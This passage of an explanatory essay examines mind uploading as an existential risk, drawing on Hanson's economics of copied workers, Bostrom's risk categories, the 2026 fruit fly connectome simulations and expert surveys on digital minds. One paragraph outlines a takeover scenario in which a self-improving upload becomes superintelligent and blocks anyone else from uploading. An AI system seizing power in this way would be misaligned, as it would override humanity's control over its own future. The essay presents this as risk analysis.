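# Could humanity copy and simulate itself out of existence? Dangers from uploaded and simulated minds

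## What uploading and copying minds would mean, and what could be lost

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. An upload would be a particular person's mind running as software. Nobody has made one, and nobody has emulated even an insect's brain. When online demonstrations using a map of the fruit fly's nervous system spread in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

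Uploading matters to human survival because software is easy to copy. A person takes nine months to make and about twenty years to raise and train, while copying an upload would require only another computer. Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to biological humans (people with human bodies and brains) if minds multiplied this way. There are no uploads to study, so they have relied on argument and economic models. Their answers range from a future in which most people become rich but no longer matter to one in which no conscious beings remain.

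### Moving a mind without understanding it

Later writers on uploading mostly build on the account in *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994). He imagines researchers who do not know how the brain as a whole produces thought, but who can recognise its small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells). For each kind of part, they have a model of how its state changes as signals reach it. They take a real brain apart, record every part, its current state and its connections, and run a simulation of the whole brain on a computer. If the models of the parts are good enough, the computer should respond to a given input much as the original brain would have.

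Hanson compared uploading a mind to porting software. A programmer who moves a program to a new kind of machine has to understand the language it was written in, but not how the program works. Building an artificial intelligence from scratch is more like writing a new program to do the same job. Hanson thought ordinary physics guarantees that a workable model of the brain's parts exists, though it might be hard to find. Thirty years on, neuroscientists still disagree about what the brain's equivalent of that language is, and whether a faithful copy would have to include hormones, non-neuronal cells or even individual molecules.

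A convincing imitation of a person is not yet an upload. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make the point with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. In their terms the diary model is a simulation, which matches outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. (Elsewhere in this literature "simulation" more often means a computed world with many inhabitants. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, counts a social simulation as large once it models at least tens of thousands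 of interacting minds, conscious or not.)

Hanson leaves open whether an upload would feel anything. He says only that it must act as if it feels, and that many people will therefore believe it does. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defines a successful upload as one that preserves the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. This requirement is much stronger than Hanson's, and no behavioural test could establish that a machine had met it.

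"Digital mind" is the wider term, for any mind running on computer hardware, whether copied from a brain or designed from scratch. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use it more narrowly, for a computer system capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, and the median respondent put the chance that brain simulations could in principle be conscious at 88%. The median probability that brain simulations would be the first conscious computer systems was only 15%, against 50% for systems built by machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already find digital minds plausible or important, so 88% may well be too high.

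Hanson in 1994, and Bostrom in his discussion of uploads, supposed that uploading would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. Comments in the survey suggest instead that emulation will come late, if at all. Much of the argument still holds if designed minds come first, since they can be copied as easily as uploads. But an upload remembers having been human, which gives it a claim to continue a human life that a designed mind would lack.

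### What copying changes

If the hardware lets someone read out an upload's state and write it into a second machine while the first keeps running, Hanson observes, the result is two identical minds that then begin to diverge. For example, if someone copies an uploaded contract lawyer on Monday morning, two lawyers with the same training and childhood memories are at work by lunchtime. By Friday, each has different memories of the week.

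The main economic advantage of copying a lawyer is that the cost of raising and teaching the original is paid only once, however many copies follow. The legal and philosophical questions are less clear. Hanson asks which copies the courts should punish when one of them commits a crime, and suggests that holding all of them responsible might be workable, with insurance to spread the fines. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

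Death would also change, because an upload with a backup would lose only the time since its last save. But an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately fill the hardware with a newer, more productive one, and Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make such replacement very frequent. The result might be enormous numbers of adult minds that could live for centuries but are deleted after a short time.

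Uploads could multiply much faster than humans. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Copies of an upload are mature from the start, so he allows that an upload population could double in days or less. Even if it doubled only once a week, a single upload would become more than eight billion in 33 weeks, roughly the present human population.

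That sum doesn't include the computers needed to run the uploads. Hanson assumed that running one brain at ordinary speed takes about 10^15 operations per second, and the same figure appears in the comments to Caviola and Saad's survey. Eight billion uploads would then need about 8 × 10^24 operations per second, and far more if a faithful emulation has to track the chemistry inside each cell. Someone would also have to pay for them. Shulman and Bostrom's condition is that manufacturers can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. For Hanson, the limits depend on who would want to pay for copies, who would try to stop them, and how hard they would try.

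Over a long enough period, unrestrained copying would outgrow the supply of resources. Bostrom notes that a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would still gain resources only polynomially, as some fixed power of the time elapsed, whereas copying would grow exponentially. Hanson's argument about falling wages starts from this difference in growth rates.

The survey gives a rough idea of what informed people expect, though Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. They asked about collective "welfare capacity", the total capacity of all digital minds to benefit or suffer. The median answers had it matching that of a billion humans after five years and a trillion after ten. The averages were far longer (89 years for the billion, even without the people who answered "never") because some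 respondents expected weak demand, government limits or shortages of computing power to hold the numbers down. Brain simulations might face more barriers to rapid growth than machine-learning systems, as was noted in the comments, so the short medians are poor evidence about uploads in particular.

### Extinction, displacement and a world with nobody in it

Dangers on this scale are usually called existential risks, a term people commonly take to mean risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential. Bostrom's original 2002 definition does not mention human beings. It covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If every biological human died out and a flourishing civilisation of uploads carried on, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, and its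 potential might be intact.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, objects to this way of talking. Most people who hear "human extinction" think of *Homo sapiens* disappearing entirely and forever. Many futurists also count our successors as human, even entirely nonbiological ones. By that definition, our species could vanish in the near future without "human extinction" having happened. Two people can therefore both say they oppose extinction when one wants to preserve the species and the other would welcome its replacement. Torres calls the second position a form of pro-extinctionism. The complaint about vocabulary seems right, but it does not by itself show that replacement would be bad.

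Torres also distinguishes *going* extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering, from *being* extinct, the state afterwards in which future people never come to exist. Gradual, voluntary uploading avoids both worries, since nobody has to die violently and the future could be full of people, if uploads count as people. Anyone who still finds the prospect terrible must believe that biological life matters in itself, that an upload does not really continue the person, or that uploads would not be conscious.

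One possible loss is biological extinction. Saad describes a scenario in which pollution and engineered diseases make the outdoors so dangerous that people choose to upload, and the biological population falls to zero over a few centuries. In this scenario, the digital successors think of us roughly as we think of extinct ancestral species.

Displacement is a different loss, in which biological humans survive but hold a shrinking share of population, wealth and power. Hanson expected something like this for people who decline to become heavily copied uploads, and wrote that they should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Eight billion people living beside 800 billion digital minds would make up about 1% of the population, even if none of them had died or become poorer.

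In the 2004 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the ordinary evolutionary sense, a type of being loses its resources to more efficient rivals until it dies out. In the other sense, it survives indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Bostrom was writing about competition between what he called eudaemonic agents, minds that keep consciousness and interests of their own, and rivals that care only for productivity, but the distinction applies equally well to biological humans among uploads.

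Which of the two happens depends largely on property rights. Bostrom argued in 2002 that near-perfect enforcement would confine the losers to a falling share, and that without it they would have to fear extinction. He wrote then that a falling share "may or may not" be an existential disaster, depending on how much potential it wastes. By 2004 he considered it a disaster regardless, because the rivals use up resources that better lives could have used. Hanson is calmer about it, since total wealth would rise and most people could end up better off in absolute terms. He is comparing the outcome with what people have now, while Bostrom is comparing it with what the future could have held.

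The loss Bostrom thinks matters most is the loss of consciousness. He imagines a society with technology far beyond ours and structures more intricate than anything that exists today, but no conscious beings. He calls it an "uninhabited society". It could have any amount of wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In his view, this world is worthless because its machines are of a kind that isn't conscious, not because biology has disappeared. He values a mind on silicon as much as a mind on neurons. Such a world has also lost its biological humans, but a world can lose them and still have conscious beings, since Saad's uploaded successors may be as conscious as we are. Telling the two worlds apart from the outside could be very hard. The median answer in Caviola and Saad's survey leaves about a one in eight chance that no brain simulation could ever be conscious. In that case, a population that uploaded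 itself for safety would have created an uninhabited society by mistake.

### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorted possible disasters into four classes, several of which could include dangers of this sort. A bang is a sudden extinction. A crunch leaves humans alive but permanently unable to develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly evolves until the things we value have disappeared or nearly so.

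The third of Bostrom's eleven bangs is that we are living in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. He ranked it below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and above a badly programmed superintelligence. He conceded that the entry might look frivolous, but said that leaving it out would be dishonest until someone refuted the argument behind it.

The first of the shrieks is a takeover by a "transcending upload". Software is easier to improve than a brain because one can run it faster, give it more computing power or refine its design. Past some point, the improved upload might be clever enough to improve itself again, and the next version might be even better at doing so. If this happened quickly, one uploaded person could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else remained roughly as intelligent as before. That person could then stop anyone else from uploading,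 and the future would reflect their preferences alone. This scenario doesn't involve copying, and biological humans might well survive it.

The first whimper is that evolution erodes our potential, or even our core values. Uploads can reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them could be quick, and it might not favour the traits we care about. Bostrom offered this reasoning as "a suggestive narrative", not a proof.

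He ordered the entries within each class by his rough sense of how likely they were, and meant the order as a starting point for discussion. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but that figure covers every danger in the paper, including asteroids and engineered viruses, and he gave no separate figure for the upload cases. Some readers will find it odd that a world in which biological humans lived contentedly forever, and never became anything else, would also count as an existential disaster, since a crunch is any permanent failure to reach posthumanity.

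The list leaves out people choosing to leave their bodies, and people handing the world over to digital minds on moral grounds. With these added, it covers the main ways copied and simulated minds might end or marginalise biological humanity. Copied workers could drive wages below what a human needs to live on, leaving people dependent on investments they might not keep. Competition among digital minds could eliminate consciousness and enjoyment. People could move into virtual worlds one by one until nobody remained outside. Digital minds might come to have, or seem to have, stronger moral claims than ours on the world's resources. And if our own world is a simulation, whoever runs it might switch it off, possibly because of something we do.

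## How close copying a mind is: the fruit fly simulations of 2026

In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a computer-generated fruit fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeated Eon's description of it as a "multi-behavior brain upload", and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported an even larger claim. Six months later, scientists published a more complete map of a fly's nervous system, and within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. These projects are still not very close to copying an animal's mind, though they are probably the closest anyone has come.

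### From a dead brain to a running model

Eon based its simulated fly on FlyWire, a map of a real female fly's brain. To make such a map, lab workers fix the dead tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each section. Software then lines up the photographs and follows every neuron from one section to the next, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two into one. People fix these errors by hand, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Mineault reports that the first version of FlyWire took about 33 person-years of this proofreading.

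The finished map, or connectome, is in effect a table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses (contact points) through which neuron *j* sends signals to neuron *i*. Another program predicts from the images which chemical each neuron likely releases. The modeller uses this prediction to make the entries for a neuron's outgoing signals positive if they excite other neurons and negative if they inhibit them.

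To simulate activity from the table, modellers give every neuron a rule for turning input into output. Most use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, in which each neuron has a voltage that incoming signals push up or down. Between signals, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, so after *t* milliseconds a push shrinks to e^(−t/τ) of its original size, where τ is a fixed time constant. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each neuron it connects to then receives a push proportional to the number of synapses between them.

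For example, suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and each signal from a neighbour adds 5 millivolts. One signal is not enough to make the neuron fire. If a second arrives 5 milliseconds later, 3.9 millivolts remain from the first, so the total reaches 8.9 and the neuron fires. If the second arrives after 40 milliseconds, only 0.7 millivolts remain, so the total reaches just 5.7 and the neuron does not fire. The simulated neuron does little more than add up its recent inputs as the effect of older ones fades.

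Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Every neuron had the same threshold and time constant. The team tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier work or from the map.

The model worked better than one might expect from something so crude. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in all 100 runs. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. They also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, then activated each type with light in living flies. The model picked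 11 types and was right about 10 of them, but it missed 4 others that also caused extension.

That makes 101 correct answers out of 106, or 95%, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Eon's announcement. The percentage makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types had any effect in real flies, so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model predicted an effect for eleven types and was right about ten. The misses also reveal two limitations of the model. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so a signal that works by quieting an already active neuron has no effect. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and at least one of the neurons it got wrong seems to depend on them.

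### Giving the brain a body

Eon's contribution was to connect this brain to a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had already published. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, such as taste neurons when the fly touches sugar, or touch neurons in the antennae when it encounters virtual dust. The brain model then computes how the rest of the brain responds. Eon's software reads a few output neurons and converts their firing into simple commands, such as turning or walking faster. The body then moves, its surroundings change, and the loop starts again.

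The brain model sends only simple commands, which separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, turn into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from the trained controllers. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from its brain, and Eon reads only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these should affect the body.

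Eon Systems acknowledged these limits, though the headlines in March gave a very different impression. Its model of the fly's visual system runs, but the company called the output "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. The simulated fly can't flee from an approaching object. The company also warned readers not to take the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior.

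### The September map

FlyWire's map stops at the neck, but on 3 September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,700 neurons and, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, is the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck. A separate map of a fly's whole nervous system, published in *Nature* in June and described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, has a competing claim to these firsts. The nerve cord matters for simulation because signals to the legs and wings pass through it. With the cord included, a modeller could in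 principle follow a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of a leg, and would have less need for hand-made shortcuts like Eon's.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Seven electron microscopes imaged less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre of tissue over 13 months, producing 160 trillion cubes of image data, each 8 nanometres on a side. Proofreading took about 44 person-years. They call the connectome complete because they believe it includes essentially every neuron that could be traced, though it doesn't include every connection. The error rates and coverage are very good by the field's standards, but the program that looked for synapses missed about a fifth of them, and about a fifth of those it reported were false. Only 40.1% of the detected connections run between two proofread neurons.

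The announcement came on a Thursday. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that by the following Monday, software engineers were showing the connectome being trained to play the games Doom and Super Mario 64. Other people connected it to Minecraft, a robot, and Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, and somebody used it to trade cryptocurrency. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly.

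### Why these are not uploaded flies

Mineault reviewed the demos whose source code he could find and concluded that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. In an animal, signals from the eyes pass through the brain and determine how the limbs move next. The maker of the Beat Saber demo said it had overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it has mostly memorised its movements and hardly uses what is on the screen.

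Other hobbyists attached the connectome to a trainable program that receives the simulated neurons' activity and learns which buttons to press. A flexible enough program can learn to play whether or not the fly's wiring contributes anything. Some went further and used machine learning to adjust the connectome's own connection strengths until it produced the right button presses, so the strengths were no longer the fly's. In Mineault's words, "the connectome is beside the point". The shuffling test of Shiu and colleagues would show whether the fly's wiring matters in any particular demo. If a scrambled brain plays Doom just as well, the fly's wiring does not explain the performance.

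Even a simulation with a genuine feedback loop would rely on an incomplete map of the brain. The map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, or the electrical properties of individual cells. Modellers guess these values, take them from the literature, or adjust them until the behaviour looks right.

Mineault also says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He offers no test for consciousness, and there is no agreed one, but none of the demos provides evidence that the brains are conscious. If a program presses the right buttons because someone trained it to, that isn't evidence either way about whether it feels anything.

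### A brain that cannot learn

For copying people, the most serious omission is learning. When an animal learns, its synapses change in strength, and over days some disappear and new ones grow. Eon Systems lists learning among the things "largely missing" from its fly, along with hormones and internal states such as hunger. A well-fed fly often ignores sugar that a starving one would rush towards, but the simulated fly reacts the same way every time.

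*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, calls models like this "frozen weights" approximations because their synapses stay as they were at the moment of death. According to the memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory. If the contract lawyer from the previous section were copied this way on Monday morning, she would know contract law and remember her childhood, but by Monday afternoon she would have no idea what the client had asked for. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude such models from their definition of a "minimal brain emulation", which requires connections that change, grow and die back. No existing model of any animal fully meets this standard.

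The gap will be hard to close, because high-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so no one can go back to the same brain a day later to see which synapses have changed. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in various ways and then taking them apart to see what changed. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. The rules are probably similar from person to person, so most of this cost would only have to be paid once. Getting them slightly wrong might produce someone recognisable rather than gibberish, but with moods and habits that drift away from the original's, much as they might after years on a strong drug.

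Flies are also an unusually easy case. Their brains are very alike, and Mineault notes that wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons in their male fly to cell types already recorded in earlier maps of other flies. A decent model of one fruit fly is therefore a decent model of fruit flies in general. Uploading a person, however, would require capturing what makes that person different from others. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain rather than a copy of any particular person. If it could learn, a generic brain might still be trained for a job and copied, so much of the economic argument about copying would apply, but it would not allow anyone to live on as software.

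### Half a million times as many neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's central nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the human brain's volume at about 30 million times that of a fly's. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

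People have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. This was mainly a test of the computers, because the team had no wiring diagram and estimated the connections from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show individual cells.

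Schons, who led the 2025 report project, gives the following estimates for a first convincing emulation. For the mouse and human figures, which he calls optimistic, he assumes that the fly-sized project succeeds.

| Animal | Neurons | Cost of a first emulation | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | under 1 million | about $100 million | in 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse | 70 million | about $1 billion | 2030s |
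| Human | 86 billion | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s |

He says that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much as he estimates, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to the end of the century. He also estimates, by simple extrapolation from current methods, that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars. That is more than his budget for the entire human emulation, so he must be assuming that prices will keep falling.

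The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to around $100 in recent projects on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. The 2026 memo gives a more hopeful estimate for the scanning step. It suggests that swelling the tissue with a gel, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes, might cut the cost of imaging a human brain from about $100 billion to perhaps $4 billion, if someone can combine two techniques that so far work only separately.

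The standard objection to all such timetables is that scientists have had the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, for forty years and still cannot emulate it faithfully. Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests, because it thrashes about so much that even the best recordings, made while it is held still, capture only half its neurons. This is a reasonable explanation for the slow progress on the worm, but it offers little reassurance about humans, because no one expects to record every neuron in a living human brain either. The plan for large brains is to work out what neurons do from what they look like after death, which Schons himself calls speculative. The forecasts are also not independent of one another. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same three to eight years for the fly, but one of the institute's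 researchers co-wrote the report, as did Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 fly model and now works on Eon's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

AI has already sped this up. Google's PATHFINDER, a program for tracing neurons, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Schons doubts that gains like this will carry through the whole process, because so much of it consists of handling wet tissue. The memo's estimates assume that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work arrives first and helps with emulation. Even then, neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and someone has to test the method on a mouse before slicing and scanning a human brain. The memo's ranges for these stages add up to between 7 and 20 months.

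### Could a map of a person spread like the map of a fly?

Four days from announcement to Doom is fast, but a little less remarkable than it looks, because the map was available before the September announcement. It had first appeared as a preprint, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. That was in October 2025, when Berg and colleagues were already offering the images, the reconstructed neurons and the table of connections for download. Scientists had also been quick to use the earlier FlyWire map. Shiu and colleagues published a model built on it in the same issue of *Nature* as the map itself.

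Several things made the fly simulations easy to share. The mapmakers wanted people to use their map, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* provides downloads and search tools. The software for simulating simple neurons is free, and a fly-sized model runs on a gaming computer, so a hobbyist needs no permission or budget. So many copies are now in private hands that nobody could withdraw the map, even if they had a reason to.

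A human map would be as easy to copy but much harder to run. The memo estimates that one person's wiring and synapse strengths would take up about 2 petabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard drives. Schons estimates that running the map would take about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest kind of neuron, and the memo puts the cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A leaked scan of a person would therefore be of little use to someone with a games console, but a government or a large AI company could run several copies. The leak would be permanent, and more people could run the scan as computers got cheaper.

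Hanson's figure of 10^15 operations per second for one brain looks low beside more recent estimates. Schons allows 1 to 10 million operations per second for a simple neuron, or roughly 10^17 to 10^18 for a whole human brain, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the total nearer 10^19. At the memo's prices, an upload would be tens to hundreds of times more expensive than a human for the same amount of thinking. Copied workers wouldn't threaten anyone's wages until an upload's hourly cost fell from $20,000 to below $50, which would take about nine halvings, ignoring any gain from running it faster.

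### What the 2025 survey asked

Caviola and Saad ran their expert survey on digital minds in February and March 2025, before the fly demos could influence the answers. The 67 participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or suffer, so a conscious simulated fly would not have qualified.

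One question was "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?", and the median answer was 73%. Participants then gave the probability that the first would exist by particular years:

| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median respondent thought a digital mind was about as likely as not to exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad mention a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public also arrived at 2050 for AI systems with subjective experience. Several participants said they had lowered their estimates to allow for a catastrophe that stops progress first.

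The groups disagreed about 2040. The median was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI research and policy people, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so this comparison isn't very reliable, but the gap fits Caviola and Saad's warning about their sample.

The median forecasts were that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after 1 year, a million after 2, a billion after 5 and a trillion after 10. The averages, which leave out everyone who answered "never", were again much longer, at about 13 years for a thousand, 33 for a million and 498 for a trillion.

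The main reason participants gave for such fast growth was that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first digital mind will already own enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies. This reasoning makes sense for machine learning but not for brain emulation, where the large initial expense is for microscopes and laboratory work, which can't be used to run more copies.

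One participant calculated that a trillion minds at 10^15 operations per second each would need 10^27, and thought this much effective computing power might well exist when the first digital mind appears. With Schons's figures for a human brain, the same trillion would need between 10^29 and 10^31. If effective computing power grows about fourteenfold a year, the rate the participant cited, the extra demand would cause a delay of only two to four years. But some of that growth comes from better machine-learning methods, which would presumably do little for a program that has to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. The delay for emulations would therefore be longer, though it is hard to guess by how much.

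### Saad's estimates

Saad also thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run at least thousands of large social simulations of some kind within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts progress. This is a fairly safe forecast, because a scaled-up strategy game with very crude simulated minds would count. He gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible, again provided that technological progress isn't halted. He is unsure whether any existing kind of computer technology is suitable, and his 60% covers every route to a conscious simulation, not just brain emulation.

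Saad estimates that if conscious simulations become feasible, there is about a 60% chance that people will run thousands of them on purpose, about a 40% chance that people will run thousands without believing that the inhabitants are conscious, and about a 25% chance that neither will happen. These add up to more than 100% because the first two can both happen. He puts the chance of a universal ban at only about 5%. Together, his estimates imply about a 45% chance that conscious simulations will be feasible and that people will run thousands of them. These are one philosopher's personal estimates, not based on a model.

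September's events make it easier to picture people running conscious simulations unwittingly, though the 40% estimate for this may seem high. The hobbyists were training a fly's connectome on Doom by 7 September, and Mineault published his post explaining why it contained no conscious being to worry about a week later.

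## Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers

People would copy a skilled human worker for profit, whereas hobbyists copied the fly's connectome because it was free and interesting. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that this profit motive would greatly lower wages for humans and uploads alike, while making the world as a whole much richer. His uploads look for jobs, take out loans and decide whether to have descendants, much as people do today.

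### The lawyer's decision

Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends mostly on whether a lawyer's wage would cover the lowest standard of living she would accept.

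A copy can start with no money, because a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its wages. Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that one of them would accept life on $30,000, and that loan repayments come to $20,000 a year. A copy would earn twice what it needs, so she agrees to be copied. Each copy adds another lawyer looking for clients, which lowers the wage slightly. She would still agree at $90,000 and at $60,000, and would stop only when the wage fell to $50,000, which just covers a copy's living expenses and loan repayments.

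If a second, equally good uploaded lawyer would accept life on $10,000, she keeps making copies of herself after the first has stopped, until the wage reaches $30,000. The wage falls even if every other lawyer finds this appalling, because she alone can supply as many lawyers as the market will take. By the end, there are more lawyers than ever and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of her, but many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

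Today, a worker with unusually low demands has little effect on anyone else's pay, because she can do only one person's work. Copying removes that limit, so the least demanding capable worker sets the wage for everybody. Hanson says this holds only if there are too many such uploads for them to conspire to keep their wages up. If all the uploads with some skill were copies of one person, they could agree to limit their numbers and charge more, just as a software company charges more for a program than another copy costs to make.

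Workers in trades that no upload has learned would be safe only for a while. If plumbers earn more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning plumbing, a lender can profit by paying for a copy to learn it. Hanson expected janitors to hold out longer than programmers, because early uploads would have poor bodies or none. He also thought a large family of copies might do badly in creative work, since its members would tend to have the same ideas. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, so even a very fast upload would need time to pick them up.

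### Why selection would favour hard lives

According to Hanson, wages might stop falling when hardly any capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going rate. Otherwise, they fall to subsistence level. An upload paid less than that could not pay for its hardware, or would become so much less productive that the lower wage saved no money.

Hanson argues that wages would keep falling toward bare subsistence, even though few productive people today would work for so little, because copying changes who is in the population. Only uploads who accept low wages would multiply. Unlike children, who often reject their parents' values, their copies would start out with exactly the same values. After enough rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from the few early volunteers who valued life even when it was hard.

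Lenders would speed this up. The borrower most likely to repay is a capable person who will work for little and adapt to almost anything, so lenders would look for such people at the start instead of waiting for competition to select them. Lenders could also try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson did not advocate this and suspected ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought someone would probably do it if it were effective.

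The lawyer in the example asks whether her copy would want to exist. But a commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that egoists who feel no connection with their copies might consent with almost no assurances about what happens to them. This is a serious gap in the argument that copying is good for the copies, because the people quickest to agree may be those who care least about how their copies fare.

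Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that earn the best long-term return on whatever they buy, including new copies, training and rest, rather than simply favouring poverty or recklessness. An upload that copied itself wildly because it liked the company of its copies would run short of money, and its lineage would eventually lose ground to more careful ones. Leisure would survive if it paid for itself. Raising children would mostly disappear, since copying an adult is cheaper.

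Attitudes to death would change too. Some ventures could pay off enormously, but the copy who attempts one would most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse, because they would see this as dying. Others might see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only the memories made since copying. Hanson expects the second group to leave more descendants.

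The initial sorting of volunteers is easier to believe than the evolution that is supposed to follow. Selection needs variation, and exact copies supply very little. Hanson acknowledges that after the first stage, values could change only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Minds would have to change much more than this for competition to eliminate consciousness, as Bostrom fears it might eventually do.

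### A thousand times as many workers

A standard textbook model shows how wages can collapse while total wealth soars. Let output be

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

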